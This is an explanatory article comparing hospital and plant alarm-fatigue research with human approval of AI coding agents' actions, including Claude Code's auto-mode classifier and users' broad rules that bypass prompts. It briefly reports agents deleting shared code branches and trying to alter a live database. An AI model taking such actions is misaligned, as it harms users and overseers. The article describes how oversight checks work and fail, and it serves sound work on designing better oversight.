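# Remedies for alarm fatigue and their use in human oversight of AI

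## What alarm fatigue is and how it resembles approving AI actions

Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many earlier ones needed no response. Most of the research comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors track heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set threshold. When Paine, Goel and colleagues published *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* in 2016, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had already made alarm safety a national goal. The Emergency Care Research Institute had ranked alarm hazards first among health technology hazards every year since 2012.

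People who supervise AI agents now face a similar stream of signals. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans and carries out a task in steps. Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers who approve actions this way in the AI company's coding agent make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Hospitals have worked on alarm fatigue for decades, so their remedies are worth examining. Whether a remedy would also work for AI oversight depends on why people stop responding, and the hospital evidence on that is weaker than the popularity of the term "alarm fatigue" suggests.

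### Actionable alarms and positive predictive value

An alarm is actionable if it requires someone to act. A nonactionable alarm is either false, as when a child's movement disturbs a sensor, or true but unimportant, as when a heart rate passes the limit but needs no treatment. Better sensors remove only false alarms. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed patients' rooms at a children's hospital and had physicians check the alarms afterwards. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, but only 13% were actionable. Of the heart-rate alarms there, 95% were accurate and 1% were actionable.

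A miss is a real problem that raises no alarm, or one that a filter or reviewer lets through. A more sensitive threshold usually reduces misses but adds false alarms. The number of false alarms it adds for each miss it prevents depends heavily on how rare real problems are.

The standard measure here is positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that point to a real problem. Let *p* be the share of cases with a real problem, *s* the share of those problems that set off an alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of problem-free cases that set off an alarm anyway. Then

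PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that produce a true alarm, and the denominator is that share plus the share that produce a false alarm.

If 10 of 1,000 cases involve a real problem, a detector with *s* = 95% and *f* = 10% raises on average 9.5 true alarms and 99 false ones (10% of the 990 cases without a problem). The PPV is 9.5 / 108.5, or about 9%, so staff check roughly ten false alarms for every real problem they find.

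Most of this detector's alarms are wrong because problem-free cases outnumber the others 99 to 1, not because the detector is especially bad. Catching all ten problems would barely raise the PPV, and halving the false-alarm rate would raise it only to 16%. If 100 of the 1,000 cases involved a real problem, the same detector would have a PPV of 51%.

### How few alarms need a response, and how responses slow

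Measured shares of actionable alarms are about as low as this arithmetic implies. Across the 24 observational studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed, under 1% to 36% of alarms were actionable. The share was 20% to 36% on adult wards, under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 3% to 13% in pediatric intensive care, and 1% on the one pediatric ward. The studies defined "actionable" differently, and each of them except one covered a single hospital. Only four met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias, and the review's tabulated results for those four still range from 0.3%, for one type of dangerous heart rhythm, to 20%.

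Alarm volume is still high. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A short alarm may still require action, but few nurses could reach the bed before it stopped.

It is harder to show that people respond more slowly as a result. Nine of the studies in the review measured response times, but only two tested whether exposure to alarms affected them. In one, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms among adult surgical patients. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond for the quarter of patients with the most alarms, 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest, and 42.3 seconds for those in between. The researchers found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms in particular.

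The other is the filmed study by Bonafide and colleagues, which covered 36 nurses and 40 patients over 210 hours. The researchers looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, and measured the time until the nurse came in or looked through a door or window. They then grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same patient had set off in the preceding 120 minutes. Their statistical model gave the following response times:

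| Nonactionable alarms in the preceding 120 minutes | Intensive care (minutes) | Ward (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The trend is steep, but the raw ward figures complicate it. The median response was 8.3 minutes in the most exposed group, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes in the least exposed. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes in the most exposed group, compared with at least 17.8 in the least exposed. The most exposed groups were also small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. And a patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours differs from other patients in ways that might themselves slow a nurse down. The sample was too small to adjust for illness or workload, and the researchers presented the result as consistent with alarm fatigue, not as proof of it.

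Researchers also lack an agreed definition of alarm fatigue, according to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications. Many of the publications described it only loosely. The review's working definition includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as reduced responsiveness. Questionnaires were by far the most common measure, and only six studies observed or measured anything directly. Much of this literature therefore records how nurses describe their experience of alarms, which may not match what they do when one sounds.

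The situation is no better in clinical decision support, the software that warns clinicians about things like drug interactions. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, using the number of alerts as a stand-in. They propose measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has yet validated that measure. Anyone using it in a review process for AI would need to establish the baseline in the early weeks, before fatigue has had time to set in.

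### Three explanations for slow responses

One explanation is learned distrust, or the "crying wolf" effect. People find that a signal is usually wrong and stop treating it as urgent. This need not be carelessness, since at a PPV of 9%, a nurse who assumes that an alarm is false will be right about 91% of the time. A larger filmed study from the same children's hospital, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* by Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues (2017), suggests that nurses do sort alarms by how likely they are to matter. As Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reported, nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about a minute but commonly took more than ten minutes to answer less critical ones. They were also faster if they had earlier answered an alarm that needed intervention. If distrust is the cause, the remedy is to raise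 the PPV by removing or correcting the alarms that are nearly always wrong.

Nurses who trust every alarm may still answer late because they have too little time. If each of the 108.5 alarms in the example took five minutes to check, checking them all would take nine hours. In the 2017 study, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with more than one in 10.6. The Voepel-Lewis result also fits a lack of time better than distrust, since responses slowed with the total number of alarms and not with the number of false ones. When time is the problem, the remedy is fewer alarms per person, which can be achieved by cutting alarms or adding staff. Making alarms more accurate helps only to the extent that it reduces their number.

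Attention also declines over a working day as people tire. HealthExec reports that nurses' response time increases by 15% for every hour of a shift, which would double it in about five hours if the increase compounds. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of tiredness, though, because nurses late in a shift have also heard more alarms. The natural remedies for tiredness are breaks, rotation and shorter shifts.

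Few studies have tried to tell such causes apart. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) did so using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received more than 1.2 million on-screen reminders about recommended care. The study tested two hypotheses. If the cause was overload, clinicians should accept fewer reminders as the reminders grew more numerous and less informative. If it was desensitization, meaning that a reminder loses its effect through repetition, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and then less often over time.

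The results favored overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But the number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference. The number of reminders in a visit seems to have mattered more than yearly workload, although annual totals only roughly indicate how rushed a clinician is at a given moment. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitization probably occurs in some settings. Retiring old alerts or changing how they look would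 address desensitization but not overload.

Mistaking another problem for alarm fatigue can lead to a remedy that makes matters worse. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians wrongly dismissed drug-interaction alerts more often than any other type, although they did not dismiss them most often overall. General fatigue would have produced similar dismissal rates for every type. The clinicians may have underrated the danger of drug interactions. If so, stating that danger more clearly would help more than limiting the alert to fewer cases, which could cause it to miss real interactions.

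### Responding to an alarm and trusting silence

People act on an alarm's silence as well as its sound. A nurse who stays with one patient because the monitor in the next room is quiet trusts that monitor as much as a nurse who runs when it sounds. Meyer first suggested separating these two kinds of trust in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to take no precautions while it is silent.

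In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. In the worked example, the PPV is 9%. Of the 891.5 cases that raise no alarm, on average only 0.5 have a real problem, so the negative predictive value is above 99.9%. A rational user would doubt this system's alarms and trust its silence almost completely.

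False alarms can make people distrust a system's all-clear signals. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes an experiment in which 60 students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which stood for a threat. Before each image, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none, and the researchers varied how often each color was right. Changing green's accuracy had no effect on how students treated red, but changing red's accuracy did affect how they treated green. Students relied on green when red was right 95% of the time, but gave it no weight when red was right only 75% of the time, even though green was 90% accurate in both cases. Earlier experiments had similarly found that false alarms lowered both compliance (acting on alarms) and reliance (trusting all-clear signals), while misses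 lowered only reliance.

False alarms can therefore make people trust a system less than it deserves. The experiment was artificial, though, because threats appeared in half the images and students learned after each one whether they had been right. Outside the laboratory, people discover a false alarm when they check it, but they may not discover a miss until harm follows, if they ever do.

### How a permission prompt resembles an alarm

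A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for a person's approval before it acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) places such checkpoints in the software around the model, which turns the model's output into actions and can hold an action until someone approves it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

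An approval prompt closely resembles an alarm. A fixed rule triggers it, it interrupts someone who is doing something else, and it usually concerns a routine action. Some of the actions are harmful. Anthropic lists cases in which an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, or tried to alter a live database. The PPV formula applies too. An agent that requests approval for every command flags all the harmful ones and all the harmless ones, so *s* and *f* both equal 100% and the PPV equals *p*. If one command in a thousand is harmful, one prompt in a thousand is worth stopping for. Such prompts carry no information about risk beyond the fact that the agent wants to act, so it is unsurprising that users approve 97% of them, as Anthropic reports.

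All three explanations for slow responses, and the distinction between compliance and reliance, could apply to the person who answers these prompts. Examining a prompt before answering it is a form of compliance, and leaving the agent alone between prompts is reliance. Any system that cuts the number of prompts therefore requires more reliance from its users.

Alarms and permission prompts differ mainly in what happens when people stop paying attention to them. When a nurse ignores an alarm, any harm comes from a problem that was already under way. An unanswered permission prompt is safe because the agent waits, but the work also stops. The user therefore always has a reason to clear the prompt, and approving it is the quickest way. Approving by habit lets the action go ahead and records the user's consent. Among medical warnings, permission prompts are most like drug alerts, rather than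 bedside alarms, because a doctor who dismisses a drug alert also lets the order through.

This difference also affects how fatigue should be measured. In the hospital studies, fatigue showed up as slower responses to alarms. Habitual approval is likely to be fast, so an organization that tracks only its reviewers' response times could mistake growing fatigue for better efficiency.

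## Deciding which alarms to keep and where to set them

Removing alarms that need no response should help whether staff are slow because they distrust alarms or because they lack time. Hospitals and process plants follow roughly the same steps. They count alarms by type and check what staff do in response to each. They then remove or silence the alarms that prompt no action, reset the defaults for the rest, and check whether staff now miss real problems. Most hospital projects have counted and cut alarms much more carefully than they have checked for missed problems.

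### Alarm rationalization in process plants

Alarm rationalization means reviewing every alarm to decide whether it should exist, and at what threshold and priority. Engineers use it in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, where a few operators in a control room oversee thousands of measurements. The alarm system at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, failed its operators badly before an explosion on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, an electrical storm upset the plant that morning. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

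The regulator, HSE, notes in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators faced a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. The excess made their response less effective, though fewer alarms would not have corrected the valve reading. HSE now advises that every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for operators to carry it out before the situation worsens.

*Alarm management questions that everyone asks* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) explains that the two alarm management standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and the international IEC 62682, are almost identical. EEMUA 191, a guideline from an association of equipment users, also gives some advice on method. Dunn and Sands define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The review team removes other messages from the alarm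 system, though they may still be worth displaying.

For each alarm that remains, the team records five things, and each has a rough equivalent for an AI agent's permission prompts:

| Recorded for a plant alarm | Equivalent for a permission prompt |
|---|---|
| Likely cause | What the agent is usually trying to do when the prompt appears |
| Consequence of not responding | The harm that could follow from approving a bad request |
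| Corrective action | What the reviewer should check, and when to refuse |
| Time available to respond | How long a proper check takes, and how long the work can wait |
| Priority | How severe the harm would be, and how hard it would be to undo |

The corrective action is often the hardest to fill in. If nobody can explain what a reviewer should check before approving a certain kind of command, the approval prompt has no defined response and would not qualify as an alarm in a process plant.

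The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives targets drawn from all three documents. In stable operation, each operator console should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor. The plant should spend less than 1% of its time in an alarm flood, which begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

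One alarm every ten minutes comes to 48 in an eight-hour day. A developer who answers hundreds of permission prompts a day deals with several times that number. That rate may not apply to permission prompts, since checking a command can take seconds, but a team can use the same reasoning by timing a careful check and working out how many prompts one reviewer can handle.

Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, in *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, describe the rationalization of alarms at their own company's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. Before the review, most alarms had the highest priority by default, and old alarms filled three or four pages of the display. Staff had left the alarm horn disabled since the plant was commissioned. Over six months, a team that included operators from every shift reviewed about 9,000 alarms. The alarm load fell by 84%, only 10 to 12 alarms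 were active at a time, and the team turned the horn back on.

The team met twice a month for at most five and a half hours, or 66 hours in all. That is less than half a minute per alarm, so the team presumably settled many alarms in groups. Scofield and colleagues don't report how many problems were missed. A careless review can remove alarms that matter. Dunn and Sands describe a well-known contractor that "rationalized critical alarms out of existence" at a company where one of them worked, which led to reportable incidents.

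Because a full review takes a lot of work, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. But if the alarm priorities are badly out of proportion, changing alarms one by one can make matters worse, and the plant needs the full review. The guidance also describes an easy way to test proposed settings, which is to work out how many of the alarms from the past month or year would have sounded under them. A team could do the same with an agent's logged actions before changing which actions need approval.

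### Asking what staff do about each alarm

Hospitals need data on which alarms cause the most trouble, on which units and for which patients, before they change any default settings (*Improving Clinical Alarm Management*, 2017). Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore began work on its alarms in 2006 and took two years to learn how to extract the right data, according to the AAMI Foundation's *Using Data to Drive Alarm System Improvement Efforts*. Staff cut each alarm record from 29 fields to six, including the bed, the cause and the duration, and chose alarms per bed per day as their main measure.

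One early count found 58,764 alarm conditions in 12 days, or about 350 per bed per day. That is 2.4 every ten minutes from a single bed, a rate that process plants would consider poor even for everything one operator oversees. Some causes were obvious once staff looked. They thought 90% of 157 alarms for interrupted breathing were false, and found that such alarms were coming from patients on ventilators.

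Maria Cvach, a nurse, and Adam Sapirstein, a physician, then went through the settings with the nurse and physician leaders of each unit. They typically worked from a 20-page list and asked about each alarm, "When this alarm goes off, what do you do?" If the answer was "nothing", they usually replaced the sound with a message on the screen. They let a unit keep an alarm if its leaders insisted. They also made modest changes to alarm limits. In all, they adjusted about 300 settings over ten months of weekly meetings.

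In the first pilot, on a 15-bed unit, high-priority alarms fell by 43%, from 16,952 to 9,647 over 18 days. The baseline was about a year old, as ECRI (the Emergency Care Research Institute) notes, so other changes on the unit could explain part of the fall. On six units the team analyzed later, alarms per bed per day fell by 24% to 74%.

Better sensor contact may help as much as new settings. Two Johns Hopkins units that replaced patients' electrodes daily had 46% and 47% fewer alarms, while crisis alarms barely changed. Improving contact removes false alarms without anyone having to decide which real problems to ignore. The comparable step for an AI agent is to fix whatever makes it request access it doesn't need.

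A team should be careful when applying the Johns Hopkins question to permission prompts, because knowing what reviewers usually do doesn't show why they do it. If they approve nearly everything, most requests may be harmless, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. Before removing a type of prompt, the team should have someone other than the usual reviewers examine a sample of approved requests and judge how many should have been refused.

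### Silencing some alarms and upgrading others

Boston Medical Center's monitors had two main audible alarms, "crisis" and "warning". On the cardiology floor, most of the noise came from warnings, which nurses rarely answered, according to Yasinski's *Decreasing Deadly Desensitization*. The hospital silenced most warnings, but still recorded them in the patient's alarm history, and upgraded the few it considered urgent to crisis alarms. In a six-week pilot, audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, according to *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (Medical Xpress, 2014).

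After alarms for slow, fast and out-of-range heart rates were raised from warning to crisis priority, they fell from 62,793 a week to 3,970, which accounts for three quarters of the overall drop. This is probably because nurses could let a warning repeat all day but had to act on a crisis alarm immediately. If the patient was well, the sensible action was to correct the limit, which stopped the alarm from recurring.

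The hospital also let nurses make that correction without waiting for a physician's order, which they had previously needed. Two nurses who agreed on a different limit could set it and then inform a doctor. Yasinski gives the example of an athlete whose resting heart rate regularly drops below the default limit of 45 beats a minute. The hospital trained nurses to support the change, and ECRI reports that every nurse had to score at least 90% in an exam on heart rhythms. A similar rule for AI agents would let two reviewers relax a prompt for one project and then notify whoever is responsible for security. This would be quicker than central approval and would still prevent one tired user from switching off a prompt alone.

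The 89% figure probably overstates the drop in total alarms, because the hospital counted only audible ones. WAMC's *Silencing Many Hospital Alarms Leads To Better Health Care* (2014) reports that the hospital had decided the vast majority of warnings needed no sound. Once it silenced a warning, it stopped counting it, even if the patient's heart rate crossed the limit as often as before. The pilot also compared one floor before and after the change, with no control group, so other changes during those weeks could have affected the result.

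When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, alarms fell by 60%, from 1 million a week to 400,000, according to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*. The drop may have been smaller than in the pilot because other units had a different mix of alarms. The pilot targeted heart-rhythm and heart-rate alarms on a cardiology floor, where heart-rate alarms alone made up about 70% of the total.

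The expansion also revealed duplicate alarms. A fast heart rate could set off two crisis alarms, one for "high heart rate" and one for "tachycardia", the medical term for a fast heart rate. ECRI reports that moving the tachycardia alarm to the lowest level cut crisis alarms by 41%.

### Thresholds and delays

An alarm that never leads to action can be silenced. Many other alarms are useful at some threshold, but moving the threshold can harm patients. In *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman compared two limits in a randomized trial of 647 patients recovering from surgery. The alarm sounded when blood oxygen saturation fell below 90% for one group and below 85% for the other. The lower limit cut alarms by 61%, but the share of patients with hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) lasting more than a minute rose from 2% to 6%, or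 about 13 additional patients among the 327 in the 85% group.

This result shows why it is hard to judge which alarms are unnecessary. Some of the alarms at 90% may have looked unimportant afterwards only because a nurse had responded and the patient's oxygen had recovered.

Delaying the alarm, so that the monitor sounds only if the reading stays past the limit for a set time, can remove about as many alarms as moving the limit. From the readings of the 90% group, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by 60%. Longer episodes would still have set off the alarm, but 15 seconds late. They did not try the delay on patients, so the result cannot show whether patients would have been equally safe. Johns Hopkins bought software that can similarly delay notifying staff of less urgent alarms, for example until an alarm has lasted a minute.

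Delaying an alarm works when the measurement can return to normal on its own. A delay would suit a monitor that tracks an AI agent's error rate or spending, but not a permission prompt, because harm such as a deleted database does not correct itself. Thresholds apply more directly, to any system that scores an agent's actions by risk and asks for approval above a certain score. A team that raises the score needed to trigger a prompt should count the harmful actions that get through as well as the prompts it avoids.

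Taenzer and colleagues used a much lower oxygen limit of 80%, with a delay, when they introduced continuous monitoring on an orthopedic ward at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. Staff had previously checked these patients only at intervals, so this result does not contradict the recovery-room trial. An alarm at 80% may well be better than no alarm, but the study did not test whether 80% is as safe as 90%.

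Even the benefit of continuous ward monitoring is uncertain. ReachMD's *Continuous Postoperative Monitoring Reduces Hypoxemia, Not Other Thresholds* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which monitoring shortened the time patients spent with oxygen saturation below 90%, but clinical events were broadly similar with and without it.

### When fewer alarms bring little relief

Cutting alarms does not always change how nurses feel about them. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes changing 17 monitor settings in a 20-bed intensive care unit and retraining its nurses. Alarms fell by a third, from 87.86 per patient-day in the ten weeks before the change to 59.18 in the ten weeks after. Of the 39 nurses, 24 completed a survey of attitudes both before and after. The researchers had decided that a shift on any question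 would matter only if at least eight nurses reported it, and no more than six did on any question.

A possible reason is that nurses were still hearing some of the most frequent alarms almost as often as before. More than 90% of the fall in alarms came from those the researchers had switched off, mostly for patterns of extra heartbeats. Blood-pressure alarms, the most common type, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient-day and made up over half of those that remained. Oxygen alarms did not fall at all, even though the monitors now averaged readings over ten seconds.

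The unit had also moved to a new building, with new monitors and phones, two and a half months before the change. Half of the nurses still wanted more training on the monitors afterwards, so frustration with the equipment may have affected their answers.

In Boston, where the reduction was much larger, the share of nurses who found the noise level acceptable rose from zero to 64%. Staff may notice an improvement only when the cut is large or affects the alarms they hear most.

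### Checking for misses

Johns Hopkins asked clinicians whether the new settings had caused them to miss anything, and Sapirstein reported that they had missed no events. Boston reviewed incident reports every day during its pilot and found none about harm involving cardiac monitoring. Both methods reveal a missed event only if someone connects a later harm with the missing alarm.

Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão reviewed nine intensive care studies in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) and found that the studies rarely measured patient outcomes directly. In one study, adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%, but in another, total alarms rose after nurses tailored limits to individual patients. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on alarm frequency,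 so the reductions at Johns Hopkins and Boston may not be typical.

Reductions can also fade. Audible alarms at Johns Hopkins had fallen from 500 to 200 per patient per day, which Andrew Currie, who ran clinical engineering there, still thought was overwhelming. He said that alarm numbers started to rise again after each change. Hospitals therefore need to keep counting alarms after a project ends.

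Teams that oversee AI agents can check for misses more directly if they log every action that goes ahead without a prompt and have people review a random sample of them. The sample must be large if harm is rare. When a share *r* of the unprompted actions is harmful, the probability of finding no harmful actions in a sample of *n* is about (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 will contain none about 74% of the time, so finding none is weak reassurance. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the team would need to find no harm in about 3,000 actions, and the reviewers would have to be able to recognize a harmful action.

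## Ranking and filtering alarms and AI approval requests

Even after a careful review, more alarms can remain than one person can examine. Some hospitals rank alarms by urgency, have staff screen them before they reach a nurse, or use software that checks one signal against another. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code now handles permission prompts in similar ways. Anthropic has published error rates that show how many interruptions its filter removes and how many harmful actions it misses.

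### Tiered alarms

Tiered alarms are sorted by urgency, with a different signal and required response for each level. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals whose prescribing software used the same service to check for drug interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and made the most severe ones hard stops, which a prescriber could not simply dismiss. The other hospital did not separate alerts by severity. Over a year, the two systems produced 71,350 alerts, and prescribers accepted them at these rates:

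| Alerts | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% compliance rate is weak evidence that prescribers paid more attention, because a hard stop works even if the prescriber doesn't read the alert. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because prescribers could still override them, yet accepted them almost three times as often where the software used tiers. A distinct display may have helped them see which alerts deserved a closer look. But the hospitals may also have differed in their staff and patients, and the study did not compare either one before and after a change. Nor did it measure how often complying was the right decision.

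Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts, has its own hard stops. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Hard stops suit actions that are almost never legitimate, because developers would soon find a way around any that blocked routine work.

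### Staff who screen alarms

*Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses’ Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where two medical assistants watch a central display of up to 96 patients' heart monitors at all hours. They can intercept an alert if it is false or needs no action, for example because the nurse already knows about the problem. They have 15 seconds to do so for a suspected lethal heart rhythm, 30 for an extremely fast or slow heart rate, and 60 for a loose lead or low battery. If they don't intercept the alert in time, the system texts the patient's nurse. If the nurse doesn't acknowledge the text in time, it goes to more senior nurses.

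In two months, the system raised 20,775 alerts, about one every four minutes. The watchers intercepted 87% of them, including 74% of the alerts for suspected lethal rhythms. Employing two watchers cost about $800 a day.

If the watchers don't get to an alert, it goes through to the nurse. Overloaded watchers therefore pass on too many alerts, which is safer than passing on too few. A team that screens an AI agent's requests could do the same by having a second reviewer take any request that the screener hasn't settled in time.

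The greater danger is that a watcher intercepts the alert for a real emergency. Staff called the resuscitation team for seven patients during the study. Only two were on these monitors, and both had low oxygen, which a different device had detected. The study therefore found no lethal rhythm that a watcher had wrongly dismissed. But Ruppel and Funk (2017) point out in *Monitor Watchers and Alarm Fatigue* that such events are too rare for a study of this size to settle the matter, and that researchers could have checked the intercepted alerts for accuracy.

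Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* does give a rate of misses for a larger program, in which technicians at an off-site unit monitor patients in several hospitals. In the program's first 13 months, 979 patients had a change in heart rate or rhythm within the hour before an emergency team was called. The technicians detected the problem and correctly notified staff in 772 of these cases (79%) and failed to do so in the other 21%. The clinic says the success rate later rose to 84%.

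Screeners can also tire. Ruppel and Funk note that watchers often work 12-hour shifts, and cite a simulation in which watchers recognized serious rhythms significantly later when they had to follow more than 40 monitors. If Bayview's two watchers split a full display evenly, each would have 48. Most watchers also work away from the ward. They can often tell from the trace that an alarm is false, but they need to know about the patient to judge whether a true alarm matters.

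### Smart alarms

A smart alarm combines several signals, or tracks how they change over time, before it sounds. For example, if the electrodes on a patient's chest come loose, the heart trace goes flat and an ordinary monitor sounds the alarm for a stopped heart. A smart alarm first checks the blood pressure in an artery, where every heartbeat produces a pulse. If the pulses continue normally, the heart is still beating and the alarm would be false.

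*Suppression of intensive care unit false alarms* describes a filter built on this principle. Its developers trained classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on alarms that people had labeled, using measurements from the blood-pressure signal, including the time of each heartbeat. The filter worked best on alarms for extreme tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rate. It suppressed 90.3% of the false alarms and 0.54% of the true ones.

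In the earlier example, a detector raised 9.5 true alarms and 99 false ones. A filter with these rates would leave about 9.4 true alarms and 9.6 false ones, raising the PPV from 9% to about 50%. Few other remedies raise the PPV this much while losing so few true alarms, though these rates come from the filter's best result.

But this kind of filter removes only false alarms. Nearly all the heart-rate alarms that Bonafide and colleagues filmed in the intensive care unit were accurate but needed no response, so the filter would have removed almost none of them. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) reviewed 69 publications and found none that sorted alarms by whether they needed a response, probably because few datasets record this. The review concludes that software can relieve alarm fatigue, but only eight of the publications included any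 kind of user study, and none of those reported more than 15 participants. There is therefore little evidence about how the software affects the people who answer alarms.

### What Claude Code users approve

If harmful commands are rare, even attentive users would approve nearly all permission prompts, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan of what it intends to do. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so this figure doesn't show that they notice danger more often in plans. But it suggests that people engage more with a decision about the direction of the work than with a single command. A team could use this by asking for approval of a plan and then checking automatically that the agent keeps to it.

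Many users have also switched off prompts themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a program can also delete files or send data. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. About half of active users have effectively removed the check on shell commands in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

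Either way, many people did what the staff of the Pasadena chemical plant did when they left their alarm horn disabled. The figures don't include whether any harm followed, or how many of these users work in an isolated environment where a bad command could do little damage. Comparing auto mode with careful approval of every command would be unrealistic, since many users had already given up approving commands that way.

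### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode divides an agent's actions into three tiers, which Anthropic describes as follows:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, using other tools that cannot change anything, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | The action goes ahead |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | The action goes ahead, and the user can review it later through version control, which records changes to files |
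| 3 | Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier decides |

The first two tiers rely on an action either changing nothing or leaving a record that the user can inspect, so they don't require judging whether the action is wise. Auto mode also ignores the very broad rules that many users have written, which would otherwise keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier.

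The classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. To clear false alarms, the same model then reconsiders any flagged action, this time reasoning step by step. Bayview's system also follows a sensitive detector with a slower, more selective check, but people do the second check.

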